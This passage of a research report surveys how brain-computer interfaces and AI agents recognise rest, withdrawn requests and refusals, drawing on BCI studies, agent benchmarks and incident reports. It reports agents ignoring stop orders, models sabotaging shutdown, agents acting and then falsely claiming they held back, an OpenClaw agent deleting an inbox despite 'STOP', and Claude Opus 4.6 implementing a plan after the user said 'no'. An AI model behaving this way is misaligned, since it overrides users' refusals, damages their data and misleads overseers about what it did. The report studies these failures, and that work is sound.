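The researchers also simulated a threshold tuned for typing speed. It cut the average time per selection from 2.61 to 1.93 seconds but raised false selections to 14.4 a minute. Someone who typed for ten minutes and rested for fifty would get about 720 unwanted characters instead of about four. The faster setting would be worthwhile only for someone who hardly ever paused.

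An error rate per decision can hide this problem, because the speller can make a decision every 53.33 milliseconds, or 67,500 times an hour. The number of false activations per hour is the number of decisions per hour multiplied by the share that the system gets wrong while the user is idle. The table compares this speller's decision rate with the infrared system's rate of one every 20 seconds.

| Idle decisions that are correct | False activations per hour, deciding every 53.33 ms | False activations per hour, deciding every 20 s |
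|---|---|---|
| 99% | 675 | 1.8 |
| 99.9% | 67.5 | 0.18 |
| 99.99% | 6.75 | 0.018 |

At its strict setting, the speller made about one error in 15,000 idle decisions. The fast setting was right more than 98 percent of the time, but that is still too many errors for the speller to be usable during a pause. The table does not account for the half-second break after each selection, which slightly reduces the number of decisions.

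False activations are much more common in some other systems. *Feel Your Reach* (Müller-Putz, Kobler and colleagues, 2022) describes a detector that used EEG to tell when 20 people without disabilities were reaching for an object. It found 54 percent of the movements and produced 1.7 false detections a minute, or 102 an hour, while people rested. In an earlier test with one person who had a spinal cord injury, a movement detector found 30 percent of attempts and produced more than three false detections a minute.

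An implant alone doesn't prevent unintended clicks. Leinders and colleagues tested a decoder on night-time recordings from an implant, and it produced 245 unintended clicks an hour. The tasks and kinds of rest differed too much for these rates to rank the technologies. A flicker-based speller can easily detect rest because its signal largely disappears when the user looks away, while a movement decoder has to distinguish an attempted movement from everything else the brain does, including dreaming.

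One solution is to use different thresholds for typing and resting. The speller's developers suggest adding a special key that the user looks at before taking a break. This would make the threshold stricter, so her first letter after the break would take longer to select. Once she had selected that letter, the speller would return to its faster setting. This method works only if she remembers to look at the key before each break.

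George, Bonnet and Lécuyer (2011), in *Freeze the BCI until the user is ready*, tried an automatic lock instead. Four people lifted a virtual spaceship by moving their feet, or imagining moving them, and then stopping. Stopping causes a burst of brain activity in a certain frequency range, which raised the ship. The lock, called an "inhibitor", delayed each round until activity in this range was calm. A burst during the movement, instead of after it, counted as a false positive.

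| | False positives out of 30, without inhibitor | False positives out of 30, with inhibitor | Correct detections out of 30, without inhibitor | Correct detections out of 30, with inhibitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real movement | 15.25 | 12.5 | 29.25 | 29.25 |
| Imagined movement | 13.75 | 9.25 | 15.5 | 16.25 |

On average, the inhibitor prevented some errors without causing more real commands to be missed, but one participant's false positives rose from 3 to 9 with real movements and from 2 to 6 with imagined ones. Without the inhibitor, everyone had three seconds to get ready. With it, he usually had less than two because his signal became calm quickly, and he said that it caught him by surprise. A longer minimum wait might have helped him. The inhibitor also started the round after ten seconds even if the signal wasn't calm, which is harmless in a game but wouldn't make sense for a wheelchair.

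### Building the cost ratio into the decoder

The spellers above use thresholds that barely reflect how bad each error is. Ahmadi, Desain and Thielen (2024), in *A Bayesian Dynamic Stopping Method for Evoked Response Brain-Computer Interfacing*, made the ratio of error costs a decoder setting. With dynamic stopping, the decoder either selects a key or waits for more data at each moment, so it responds quickly to a clear signal and more slowly to a noisy one.

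Their method also uses flickering keys. At each moment, it gives every key a score for how well the EEG matches the response expected for that key. During calibration, it learns which scores are typical for the key the user is looking at and which are typical for the others. The two sets of scores overlap at first and separate as data accumulates. The decoder selects a key when:

P(score if she is looking at this key) / P(score if she is not) > (p₀ / p₁) × ζ

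Here p₁ is the probability, before seeing any EEG, that she is looking at this key, and p₀ is the probability that she is not. Zeta (ζ) is the cost of a false positive divided by the cost of a false negative. This is the earlier threshold formula, p > M / (M + R), rewritten as odds.

With 36 equally likely keys, p₀ / p₁ is 35. If ζ is 1, a key's score must be more than 35 times as probable if the user is looking at that key as it would be if she were looking at another, which makes the decoder just over 50 percent sure. If ζ is 20, the ratio must exceed 700, and the decoder must be more than 95.2 percent sure. The formula also works when some letters are more likely than others. With ζ at 20, a letter with a prior probability of 10 percent would need a ratio above 180, while one with a prior probability of 1 percent would need a ratio above 1,980. Ahmadi and colleagues tested only equally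 likely keys.

The researchers tested the method on existing recordings from 12 people, with values of ζ from one ten-billionth to ten billion. Raising ζ made the decoder slower and more accurate, though the effect varied a lot between people. The decoder's precision, the share of its positive decisions that were correct, reached 0.75. One rival method peaked at just under 0.2. Another peaked at 0.44 according to the paper's results section, but 0.32 according to its discussion section.

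At the same average speed, the new method was usually somewhat less accurate than the other methods, although the differences were often within the margin of error. Ahmadi and colleagues expected this because they had designed the method to reduce the total cost of errors, not their number.

Ahmadi and colleagues give the example of an emergency alarm, where missing a call for help is the worse error, so ζ should be below 1. In a speller, a false negative usually only causes a delay, because the decoder checks again a moment later. ζ then compares a wrong selection with that delay, which is a reason to set it high for anything hard to undo. In the test, though, the decoder had to choose the most likely key after 4.2 seconds, whatever the value of ζ. The participants were always looking at a key, so the test didn't include rest. A device for everyday use would need to discard a selection when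 time ran out, an option the researchers mention.

### Catching a command the user wants undone

When people notice a mistake, their brains produce a characteristic response called an error-related potential. The mistake can be their own, someone else's, or one made by a brain-computer interface. A device that detected this response could reverse its last action without waiting for another command, which is especially useful when issuing commands is slow.

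Researchers first detected these responses at known moments, such as just after a speller displayed a letter. This is easier than monitoring a continuous movement, which can go wrong at any time. In an early experiment that Müller-Putz and colleagues describe, 15 people steered a cursor and sometimes lost control of it. Given the relevant points in the recording, the classifier identified 81.8 percent of the errors and 96.4 percent of the correct movements. When it searched the whole recording, the figures fell to 64.5 and 84.0 percent.

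*Online asynchronous decoding of error-related potentials* (Lopes-Dias, Sburlea and Müller-Putz, 2019) tested continuous detection of error responses in real time. Fifteen people without disabilities guided a robot arm to a target by moving their right hand. In 30 percent of trials, the robot suddenly stopped following their hand and rose five centimetres. If the classifier detected an error response, the robot came back down and the person regained control.

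The response typically peaked about a third of a second after the error and then dipped at just over half a second. The classifier examined a 450-millisecond window of EEG, checked again every 18 milliseconds, and reported an error when two consecutive windows passed a threshold. It detected 70 percent of the errors and raised no false alarm in 86.8 percent of the correct trials. A detection at any point after the error counted as a success, so some of the 70 percent may have been false alarms that happened to come after an error.

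The false alarms matter more when errors are rare. The table applies these two rates to 100 movements.

| Movements that go wrong | Errors caught | Correct movements interrupted | Alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 21 | 9.2 | 69% |
| 5 | 3.5 | 12.5 | 22% |
| 1 | 0.7 | 13.1 | 5% |

With 30 errors in 100 movements, the detector is worth having even if an uncorrected error is only half as bad as a needless interruption. With five errors, an uncorrected error has to be at least 3.6 times as bad as a needless interruption, and with one error, nearly 19 times as bad.

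To keep the experiment flowing, the researchers recorded the false alarms but didn't let them affect the robot, so the participants never experienced the interruptions. In real use, a false alarm would stop a movement that the user wanted. She might well perceive this as another error, and her response could set off the detector again.

The detector also needs to work for people with paralysis. In a follow-up with eight people who had spinal cord injuries and eight who did not, Müller-Putz and colleagues report that the response was weaker on average and more varied in the injured group. In both groups, detection was better than chance for people who showed a clear response. The classifier had learned from other people's recordings, so participants didn't need a long calibration session.

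An error-related potential shows that the user noticed something wrong, which is not quite the same as a refusal. It doesn't show what she wants instead, and it would probably be absent if the device did what she asked and she then changed her mind, since there would have been no error.

The response also comes after the action, which limits its use. A device could use it to remove an unwanted letter or stop a robot arm, but not to recall a sent message. For actions that can't be undone, the device has to let the user cancel beforehand.

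In 2016 Matthias Schultze-Kraft and colleagues tested how late people can cancel a voluntary movement. Participants chose when to press a pedal with their foot. Before a voluntary movement, brain activity slowly builds up in a pattern called the readiness potential. A computer monitored participants' EEG for this pattern and turned on a red light when it predicted a movement. Participants lost points if they pressed the pedal after the light came on. They could still cancel if the light came on more than about 200 milliseconds before the movement was due to begin, but if it came on later, they could not avoid starting the movement.

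A person can prepare to do something and still decide against it, which is a problem for BCIs that try to respond quickly by detecting preparation. In another study that Müller-Putz and colleagues summarise, a classifier detected that people were about to reach for a target before they moved, with an average accuracy of 73 percent. A robot arm that acted on such a signal might feel more responsive, but it could carry out movements that its user would have cancelled. Waiting a fraction of a second longer would leave the user a chance to change their mind.

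### Keeping private thoughts private

People with implanted speech decoders have another reason to want the device to ignore them sometimes, because it may pick up their inner speech. Kunz and colleagues, whose 2025 study in *Cell* introduced the unlocking keyword described earlier, recorded from the motor cortex of four people with paralysis. They found that imagined speech produces a pattern of activity similar to that of attempted speech, but weaker. Their decoder could also pick up some inner speech they hadn't asked participants to produce, such as numbers while participants silently counted shapes on a screen.

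The researchers tested two safeguards. For devices that decode attempted speech, they included inner speech in the training data, labelled as silence, so the decoder learned to ignore it. For devices that decode inner speech, the decoder produced nothing until the user imagined the keyword phrase "chitty chitty bang bang", which it recognised more than 98 percent of the time.

Labelling private speech as silence gives the decoder examples of what not to respond to. Schippers and colleagues found that decoders trained only on speaking also responded when people were listening, and the same approach might help with that problem.

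A keyword is better suited to inner speech because a sentence meant for others and a private thought may produce similar brain activity. The user is unlikely to think an unusual keyword phrase by accident, and can try again if the decoder misses it. But the keyword offers no protection once the device is unlocked, so the device should lock again after a pause and make it easy for the user to lock it sooner.

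### What carries over to text

Chat assistants mostly avoid the problem of rest, but software that acts without a new message has to recognize when the user wants nothing done. If an agent checks an inbox every minute and wrongly acts on one check in a thousand, it will take about ten unwanted actions a week. For such an agent, the number of unwanted actions per week is more informative than an accuracy of 99.9 percent.

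An assistant that reads text can also use a cost ratio, but it usually can't gain evidence by waiting. A BCI gets more data every fraction of a second while the user keeps looking at a key. An assistant that is unsure what "leave it" means won't learn more by rereading the words, so it has to ask the user or check something else, such as whether the restaurant has already confirmed.

In text systems, the closest equivalent of the error-related potential is a user immediately pressing "undo" or typing "no, not that one". This correction takes longer and depends on the user noticing the mistake and being able to respond, but it gives the system much better information about what she wants.

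The accuracy figures from these experiments don't apply to text assistants, and Séguin and colleagues found that they may not even apply to patients when the tests used healthy volunteers. Similarly, a text assistant tested on clear refusals from fluent, unhurried adults could do worse with people who are confused, exhausted or writing in a second language.

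## Benchmarks: agents whose user changes course, and agents that should not act

A user may change her mind when a text agent is halfway through a job. By then the agent may have filled in forms, opened pages and drawn conclusions from the old request, so it has to correct these as well as understand her message. Some benchmarks test this by changing the request while the agent is working. Others give the agent a task that it should recognise as a mistake without being told to stop.

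### Changing a request halfway through

InterruptBench, a web-browsing test by Zou and colleagues, uses 165 tasks on working copies of five websites: a forum, a code-hosting site, an online shop, a shop's administration pages and a map. The researchers used Claude Opus 4.5 to split each task into an opening request and a later message that together amount to the original task. The later message supplies a missing detail (an addition), corrects a wrong one (a revision) or drops an unnecessary one (a retraction). The right answer stays the same, so the original automatic checks still work.

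They first let the agent carry out the opening request and counted its actions. They then replayed the first 60 percent of those actions, inserted the message and let the agent continue. They also checked how often the uninterrupted run happened to satisfy the final request. In each cell below, the first figure is the share of tasks completed with the message and the second is the share completed without it.

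| Model | Addition | Revision | Retraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 55% / 13% | 54% / 2% | 52% / 30% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44% / 13% | 41% / 4% | 39% / 26% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 38% / 8% | 37% / 5% | 38% / 18% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 30% / 12% | 26% / 2% | 30% / 16% |
| Qwen3 | 27% / 8% | 26% / 1% | 28% / 20% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 22% / 8% | 18% / 2% | 19% / 13% |

The best model completed only about half the tasks, but web tasks are also hard without interruptions. The comparison runs lacked the later message, so the table doesn't show how well the agents would have done if they had received the whole request at the start. All six models date from 2025, and much stronger ones now exist.

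One of the additions shows how an agent can acknowledge a change without acting on it. A user wants to compare the walking and driving times from downtown Pittsburgh to Carnegie Mellon University. The agent opens the map's directions page, enters the starting point and clicks "Go". The user then asks to start from Randyland, an art museum elsewhere in the city. In the failed run, the agent acknowledged the message but left the old starting point in the "From" box, so it compared the times for the wrong journey. In the successful run, it replaced the starting point and had the map recalculate both routes before answering.

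The failed agent recognised the change but didn't carry it out. Someone who read only its reply to the interruption would have thought it had understood.

The effect of timing varied between models. Opus 4.5 completed 47 percent of tasks when the message arrived a fifth of the way through and 57 percent when it arrived four fifths of the way through. Sonnet 4.5 completed 47 percent with the early message and 42 percent with the late one. A late message leaves the agent with more old work to correct, but also more work it can reuse.

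### Why ignoring a retraction costs little

The retraction column is the most relevant to this report's subject but also the least informative. Opus 4.5 completed 85 tasks after a retraction, and it also completed 44 of those when it was not given the retraction. For revisions, the equivalent figure was 3 of 89. An agent that missed every retraction would therefore still get a respectable score.

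This is surprising, because the researchers required every message to change the correct answer. Perhaps some agents had overlooked the extra condition from the start, or the automatic checks accepted an answer to the narrower request. Receiving a retraction mainly saved the agents work. Opus 4.5 averaged 12.1 actions with the message and 20.2 without it.

A bigger limitation is that no user cancels the whole task. The interruptions only supply information that helps the agent finish, so an agent incapable of stopping could still get full marks.

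*When Users Change Their Minds* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) addresses the overlap problem with a benchmark called IntentFlux. The benchmark turns coding, mathematics, database and other tasks into conversations in which the user adds, replaces and withdraws requirements. It keeps a withdrawn requirement only if obeying it would change the grade. For example, if a user asks for a rounded total and then says not to round it, an agent that still rounds should fail.

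All eight models tested did much worse after conversations in which the user changed course. Claude Opus 4.7 got full marks on 59 percent of the 125 tasks when the final request came in a single message, 34 percent after a conversation with few changes, and 18 percent after one with many. GPT-5.4 fell from 61 percent to 38 percent and then 22 percent.

Long conversations can confuse a model even when the request stays the same. To check for this, the researchers gave the final request at the start and then added neutral messages confirming that nothing had changed, until the conversation was as long as the original. The average score was 0.734, compared with 0.778 for a single message and 0.469 for conversations with changes, so length explains little of the drop.

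Working out which requirements still apply is only part of the difficulty. In another experiment, giving the model a correct list of the current requirements raised its score from 0.367 to 0.549, still well below 0.778. The old conversation was still in the model's input and may have continued to influence the answer.

IntentFlux exaggerates how often people change their minds, since its hardest conversations averaged 37 turns in an initial trial. It also mixes replaced requirements with withdrawn ones, and most of its tasks require only a final answer, so the agent has nothing to undo. *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (2026) found a similarly widespread drop across commercial and open models. It grades only the final outcome, so it can't show whether an agent followed an outdated instruction or failed for some other reason.

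*Joi-Bench-Task* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) came closer to testing a real cancellation. A user asks a voice agent for five things, then withdraws one while the agent is still working, perhaps because a relative has already found the answer. The agent should drop that request and report the other four results. In other versions of the same 20 scenarios, the user changes nothing, adds a request or asks for one result first.

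The researchers scored separately whether the agent dropped the withdrawn request and whether it delivered everything else. This is a good way to test a partial cancellation, because an agent that abandoned all five requests would fail the second score. When users changed their requests, the best of five commercial voice agents delivered all the required results in only 55 percent of cases. That figure reflects missed requests and does not count ignored withdrawals. Ignoring a withdrawal would do little harm here, since the user would only hear a result she no longer needed.

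### Telling an agent to stop

*Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?* (Munirathinam, 2026) tested whether an agent would obey an explicit order to stop everything. The agent had to check a server's disk space, memory and other health metrics, then write a summary. After its first or second command, it received a notice that the operation had been halted and that it should issue no more commands. The notice appeared either at the end of the command's output or as a message in the conversation.

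GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, both from 2024, did not stop in any of 40 trials. They never mentioned the notice asking them to stop when it was in the command's output. When it was a message, they mentioned it in all 20 trials, but typically only after running the remaining commands and writing the summary. When Munirathinam repeated the test with the notice in the output, Gemini 2.5 Flash stopped in 16 of 20 trials.

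An agent may have good reason to ignore an instruction in a command's output, because attackers can plant instructions in files and web pages. That doesn't excuse ignoring a message in the conversation, where an agent's legitimate instructions normally come from.

A model's willingness to stay out of a system is also a poor predictor of whether it will stop once inside. In a related test, agents connecting to the server received a notice to withdraw. GPT-4o-mini withdrew in all 20 trials, though it never stopped midway in the other test. Gemini 2.5 Flash withdrew in only 11 of 20, fewer times than it stopped midway.

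Munirathinam also tested six models on a simulated task. Gemini 2.5 Flash stopped in every trial, but the other five, including Claude Sonnet 5, stopped in only 8 of 100. A harness that ended the run when it detected the notice stopped the models in all 120 trials, a guaranteed result because the model never got another turn.

These notices came from a server on behalf of its operator, not from the user who set the task, and the health check only read information. An agent might take "stop" more seriously if it came from its user or if the next command would delete something. But agents have also resisted more forceful interruptions. Munirathinam cites a 2025 experiment by Schlatter and colleagues in which models received a warning that their computer would shut down before they could finish. Several sabotaged the shutdown at rates of up to 97 percent, even when explicitly told to allow it.

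A model can also fail to stop within a single reply. Reasoning models write out their working before they answer, sometimes for several minutes. Wu, Miroyan and colleagues (2025), in *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?*, interrupted this working at set points in mathematics and coding problems. When they closed the reasoning section early to force an answer, models often continued reasoning inside the answer, making it up to ten times its usual length. When they instead asked for a faster answer, some models abandoned their reasoning almost immediately, and accuracy on hard problems fell by up to 30 percent.

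Corrections caused even more trouble, lowering accuracy by up to 60 percent when they arrived late. In one coding problem, judges gave scores from 0 to *y*, and the correction changed the lowest score to 1. A model went back to the original problem, found the contradiction and began to doubt the correction. Such doubts accounted for about 80 percent of the errors when corrections arrived 30 percent of the way through. Adding a sentence in the model's voice, saying that it had verified the correction came from the user, fixed this on two easier sets of mathematics questions and helped on harder ones.

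A model that suspects a correction is a mistake might suspect the same of a cancellation. But Wu and colleagues didn't test cancellations, and they inserted the corrections into the model's own reasoning, which may have given it more reason to question them. They tested mainly open models, because commercial ones don't let outsiders interrupt their reasoning.

### Agents that should hold back without being told

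In *AGENTABSTAIN*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents notice when they shouldn't go ahead with a task. They used language models to generate 263 pairs of tasks in 42 simulated environments with tools such as email, files and banking. Each pair consists of a sound task and a copy with one change that makes it wrong to proceed. For example, the changed version of a request to send a patient's record to a colleague might not say which patient. Three annotators checked 100 of the pairs, and each judged at least 94 percent of them well designed.

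An agent passes the faulty task by refusing or asking a question without taking the critical step. It passes the pair only if it also goes ahead with the sound task. An agent that always acts fails every faulty task, and one that always refuses fails every sound task, so both have a paired accuracy of zero. An agent that ignores the content and acts at random with probability *p* passes a pair with probability *p*(1 − *p*), which is at most 25 percent. Averaging over both kinds of task would give all three agents 50 percent.

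The benchmark covers 17 models, and the table shows eight of them.

| Model | Sound tasks passed | Faulty tasks passed | Paired accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.5% | 65.4% | 59.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.5% | 79.0% | 59.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 83.1% | 66.4% | 53.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 87.4% | 61.1% | 52.5% |
| GPT-5 | 74.6% | 69.8% | 49.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 91.7% | 43.6% | 39.7% |
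| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 87.0% | 42.8% | 36.9% |
| GPT-4o | 82.1% | 44.2% | 33.0% |

On average, the 17 models passed 80.6 percent of the sound tasks and 59.1 percent of the faulty ones. Only Opus 4.7 did better on the faulty tasks than on the sound ones. Models that were good at completing tasks were not noticeably better at recognising which ones to leave alone.

Gemini 3.1 Pro and Opus 4.7 tie for first place, but they make different errors, and paired accuracy doesn't show which would do less harm. Paired accuracy also counts silently doing nothing as failing the faulty task, since the user never learns what was wrong. If silent stops count as restraint instead, Opus wrongly goes ahead on 3.5 fewer of every 100 faulty tasks than Gemini, but fails 14.3 more of every 100 sound tasks. When faulty and sound tasks are equally common, Opus is the better choice if wrongly going ahead is more than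 about four times as bad as failing a sound task. If only one task in twenty is faulty, wrongly going ahead has to be about 78 times as bad.

Liu and colleagues also separated how well a model distinguishes the two kinds of task from how readily it acts. Let *H* be the share of faulty tasks on which the model holds back, judging by its reply, and *F* the share of sound tasks on which it does so. Then:

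d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a share into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, measured in standard deviations, so 50 percent becomes 0 and 84 percent becomes about 1. A higher d′ means the model is better at telling the tasks apart, and a positive c means it leans towards acting.

Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 were about equally good at telling faulty tasks from sound ones (d′ of 1.73 and 1.78), but GPT-5.5 had a higher threshold for holding back (c of 0.47, compared with 0.01 for Opus). These values imply that Opus held back on about 80 percent of faulty tasks and 19 percent of sound ones, compared with 66 and 9 percent for GPT-5.5.

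Developers can shift this balance with a written instruction. Liu and colleagues added a strict policy telling agents to check each request and to stop if a check failed. Gemini 3 Flash then passed 75 percent of the faulty tasks, up from 44 percent, while its success on sound tasks fell only from 92 to 85 percent.

The same policy made Opus 4.7 very cautious. Its pass rate rose from 79 to 93 percent on faulty tasks but fell from 76 to 56 percent on sound ones, and its paired accuracy fell by about eight points. Someone choosing by paired accuracy would reject the policy. But with equal numbers of each kind of task, the policy would be worth using if failing a faulty task were more than 1.4 times as bad as failing a sound one.

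The agents did not seem to adjust their caution to the consequences. They passed 58.5 percent of the faulty tasks that involved changing something, such as sending an email or deleting a file, and 61.8 percent of those that involved only retrieving information.

### Acting first and declining afterwards

In 115 runs, or 2.6 percent of the runs with faulty tasks, the agent took the critical step and then reported that it had held back. Liu and colleagues call this post-hoc abstention. Seven models cancelled a flight before pointing out that the instructions for rebooking it contradicted each other. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 acknowledged that a required check was unavailable but transferred $500 anyway.

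An unwanted action is worse when the agent falsely claims it did not act, because the user then has no reason to look for the damage while she can still repair it. A test has to inspect the agent's tool calls, because a grader who read only the final reply could mark such a run as a success.

When a user asked for a $5 million transfer from a personal account, three models tried to make it without asking for confirmation. The transfers failed only because the simulated account held too little money.

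Some tasks had problems that became visible only during the work, such as a calendar entry that contradicted the user. In 74 percent of failures on these tasks, the agent had already received the tool result that revealed the problem and went ahead anyway. Only 3 percent of these failures happened because the agent acted before it could have known about the problem.

AgentAbstain does not test whether agents obey a refusal. Nearly all its faulty tasks contain a missing detail, a contradiction, a broken or absent tool, or an unusual risk. The user still wants something done and never says no. An agent could be bad at noticing that a bank transfer looks suspicious, which requires judgement, yet reliably follow "don't send it", which mainly has to be understood and obeyed. Liu and colleagues suggest that future work examine follow-up messages in which the user clarifies or overrides a request.

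Luo, Wen and Wang's *Agentic abstention* (2026) adapts existing web, command-line and question-answering tests so that some tasks become impossible, then measures whether agents stop and how quickly. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian's *Designing for doubt* (2026) uses 144 scenarios to evaluate a checkpoint that blocks a tool call when the agent lacks information, verification or authority. The cases of missing authority are the closest to a standing limit on what the agent may do, but both studies focus mainly on problems with the task.

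### The missing experiment

None of these benchmarks measures whether an agent obeys "don't" as reliably as "go ahead". An experiment that did so would have to vary only what the user wants.

Suppose an agent is handling a $20 subscription that is about to expire. Renewing it against the user's wishes costs her $20, and failing to renew it when she wanted it costs her a $20 fee to rejoin. The agent knows from the start that the two errors cost the same. The researchers run the agent up to a chosen point, copy the whole session, and continue each copy with a different message.

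| | The user wants the renewal | The user doesn't want the renewal |
|---|---|---|
| **The agent has paused for approval** | "Yes, go ahead and renew it" | "No, don't go ahead and renew it" |
| **The agent is already working** | "Yes, keep going and renew it" | "No, don't keep going and renew it" |

Both rows are necessary because an agent can be right by accident. If it is already working and ignores every message, it will appear to obey every "keep going" and no "don't". If it has paused and ignores every message, the pattern reverses. Comparing the rows would show whether agents miss refusals because they misread them or because they tend to continue whatever they are doing. Another copy should receive a neutral message, such as "I'm back at my desk", to show what the agent does by default.

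Models can misread "not" in both requests and refusals, so some requests should contain a negative word ("don't wait, renew it") and some refusals should not ("let it expire"). People who don't know the purpose of the experiment could rate the clarity of each message beforehand, so that the researchers can choose requests and refusals that are equally clear.

The harness should deliver each message before the same model call, with the same number of steps left before the payment. The researchers could then repeat the test with the message one step before the payment, ten steps before it, and separated from it by a context compaction. They should also confirm from the log that the model received the message in time, because a delay in the message queue would otherwise look like disobedience.

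Once the researchers have results for equal costs, they can raise the price of the subscription to $2,000 and leave the rejoining fee at $20. An agent should obey a clear message whatever the price. But at the higher price, a good agent would ask or hold back more often after an ambiguous message such as "leave it", which might mean "leave the subscription running".

Researchers should use the payment log to judge whether the agent complied, and score the agent's own account of its actions separately. If the agent asks a question, a simulated user should answer truthfully, and the researchers should apply a small penalty for the interruption. They should report missed refusals and missed requests as separate rates, alongside the share of pairs that the agent handled correctly.

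Such an experiment would need to be larger than the existing benchmarks. If an agent missed 4 percent of refusals and 2 percent of requests, and the errors were independent, researchers would need about 1,150 pairs for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the 5 percent significance level. The pairs should come from many different scenarios, because repeating one scenario reveals little about the others. Even an agent that obeyed 300 refusals in a row could be missing as many as one in a hundred.

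The pattern of failures would also suggest what to fix. If agents missed refusals mainly while they were already working, developers would need to improve how agents handle interruptions. If agents also treated "no" as permission after pausing for approval, the problem would be how the model interprets refusals. If they followed "let it expire" but not "don't renew it", the likely cause would be trouble with negation.

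## Incident reports: when "no" and "stop" did not work

Until someone runs an experiment like that, much of the evidence that agents ignore a plain "no" comes from users' public complaints. These cases involve real refusals and sometimes real damage, which benchmarks mostly lack. But a user usually can't see why the system ignored her, so her explanation may be wrong, and the agent's may be too.

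### The OpenClaw inbox

The OpenClaw agent described earlier was wiping the inbox of Summer Yue, who directs AI alignment work at Meta. She had told it not to act until she said so, a routine that had worked for weeks on a small test inbox. In February 2026 she tried it on her real inbox, and the agent began deleting emails without asking. She told it several times from her phone to stop, but it continued until she ran to the Mac mini hosting it and shut the agent down there.

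Willison (2026) quotes Yue's post and describes her screenshot, which shows some of the agent's commands. One, labelled "Nuclear option", was meant to trash everything older than 15 February that wasn't on a list of emails to keep. Another came with a note to "keep looping until we clear everything old". The agent seems to have been methodically emptying the inbox.

Yue could see these commands and that her messages made no difference, but she couldn't see what text the model was working from. She concluded that her real inbox was so large that it had triggered compaction, and that the agent had lost her instruction in the process. Slashdot's *Meta AI Security Researcher Said an OpenClaw Agent Ran Amok* (2026), which summarizes TechCrunch's article, presents this as her belief.

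Her explanation is plausible. Wang and colleagues' agent, which had a nearly identical instruction, also started deleting email only after compaction. But it sometimes deleted email even when the researchers restated the limit, so losing the instruction isn't the only possible cause. OpenClaw saves full transcripts, and the summary in Yue's transcript would show whether her limit survived. Neither Willison nor Slashdot quotes that summary.

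If Yue is right that compaction caused the failure, the agent's weeks of good behaviour were almost no evidence of how it would treat her real inbox, because the test inbox was too small to trigger compaction. Longer testing on that inbox would not have exposed the problem. A full-sized copy of the real inbox would have been a much better test.

Yue later asked the agent whether it remembered her rule. It replied that it did, and that it had broken the rule. Her question had just restated the rule, so the agent could have taken it from there, and its reply doesn't rule out her explanation. When asked to explain itself, a language model produces a plausible answer from the text it has, whether or not that text reveals the cause. The agent's apology would probably have looked much the same whether it had forgotten, misread or ignored the rule.

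### Why "STOP OPENCLAW" didn't stop it

At 6:00 p.m. Yue asked the agent what it was doing. Over the next three minutes she sent "Do not do that", "Stop don't do anything" and "STOP OPENCLAW". Any recent language model should understand these messages, so the most likely explanation is that the model didn't receive them in time.

OpenClaw's harness compares each incoming message with a list of stop phrases. If the message matches, the harness halts the agent without waiting for the model to read it. OpenClaw's *fix(auto-reply): expand standalone stop phrases*, a code change released in the same week as Yue's post, expanded the list. The old list had six words ("stop", "esc", "abort", "wait", "exit" and "interrupt") and the command "/stop", and the whole message had to match. "Stop" alone would have halted the agent, but the harness treated "stop" with the agent's name added as an ordinary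 message. The developers' automated tests checked that "stop please" would not halt the agent.

| Message | Halted the agent under the old list | Halts it under the new list |
|---|---|---|
| "stop" | Yes | Yes |
| "stop please" | No | Yes |
| "Do not do that" | No | Yes |
| "Stop don't do anything" | No | Yes |
| "STOP OPENCLAW" | No | Yes |

The code change left out "do not do that", but the developers added it before the release. The release notes from OpenClaw (2026) also mention stop words in at least nine other languages. They don't name Yue, but the new list contains all three of her messages, which is unlikely to be a coincidence.

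Matching whole messages keeps an agent from halting when a user asks for a hotel near the bus stop. But a mistaken halt usually delays the user by only a few seconds, while Yue lost part of her inbox when her agent failed to halt. Given that difference, the old list was much too strict. The new list accepts more phrases, but "leave my email alone" would presumably still not match any of them.

A setting determined how OpenClaw handled messages that didn't match. According to OpenClaw's *Command Queue* (2026), a manual page from early January, it held new messages by default until the agent finished its current run, then combined them into one message for the next run. A mid-January copy of the manual hosted by openskynet lists the same default. If Yue's agent used this default, her messages would have reached the model only after the run ended. OpenClaw made mid-run delivery the default only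 later.

On this account, two things went wrong. The agent deleted email because compaction had removed the limit, which is a failure of retention. It then kept deleting because the harness didn't recognise her messages as an order to stop and held them back from the model. This recognition failure in ordinary software caused a delivery failure, so the model may never have had the chance to obey.

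That account depends on Yue's version and settings, which neither Willison nor Slashdot reports. If her agent passed messages on during a run, the model received "STOP OPENCLAW" and continued anyway. The model itself would then have failed to recognize the command or to carry it out, which is far more worrying because a longer list of phrases would only hide the problem. Shutting the agent down at the computer worked because it depended on neither the list nor the model.

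OpenClaw's developers have since added a test for a related problem. According to the May release notes (OpenClaw, 2026), it checks whether the agent stops cleanly after a user denies it permission to read local files.

### "Shall I implement it? No"

*Shall i implement it?* (bretonium, 2026), posted in March 2026, shows a screenshot of a coding session with Claude Opus 4.6 in which the refusal clearly reached the model. The agent had drawn up a plan and asked whether to implement it. The programmer answered "no", and the agent started to implement it.

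Some readers suspected that an earlier instruction, missing from the screenshot, had told the agent not to wait for permission. The programmer responded by publishing the full session. An extract with the model's reasoning appears on frontpage, a site that copies discussions from the forum Hacker News. A reader who reported reading about 4,000 lines of the session made fun of the project but didn't mention any such instruction.

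The model first interpreted the user's "no" as an objection to being asked for permission, "meaning 'just do it, stop asking'". It decided to reread the message, then noticed an automatic reminder that its mode had changed "from plan to build" and that it was no longer limited to reading files. It took the reminder as confirmation that the user wanted it to go ahead without asking.

Commenters identified the program as OpenCode, an open-source coding agent. In Plan mode, the agent can read files and discuss changes but not make them. In Build mode, it can edit files. The Real Python tutorial *Implementing the Plan* tells users who are happy with a plan to press Tab to switch to Build mode and then type something like "Implement your plan". Most users, then, switch modes and approve the plan at about the same time. The reminder described only what the agent could now do, but the model treated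 it as evidence of what the user wanted.

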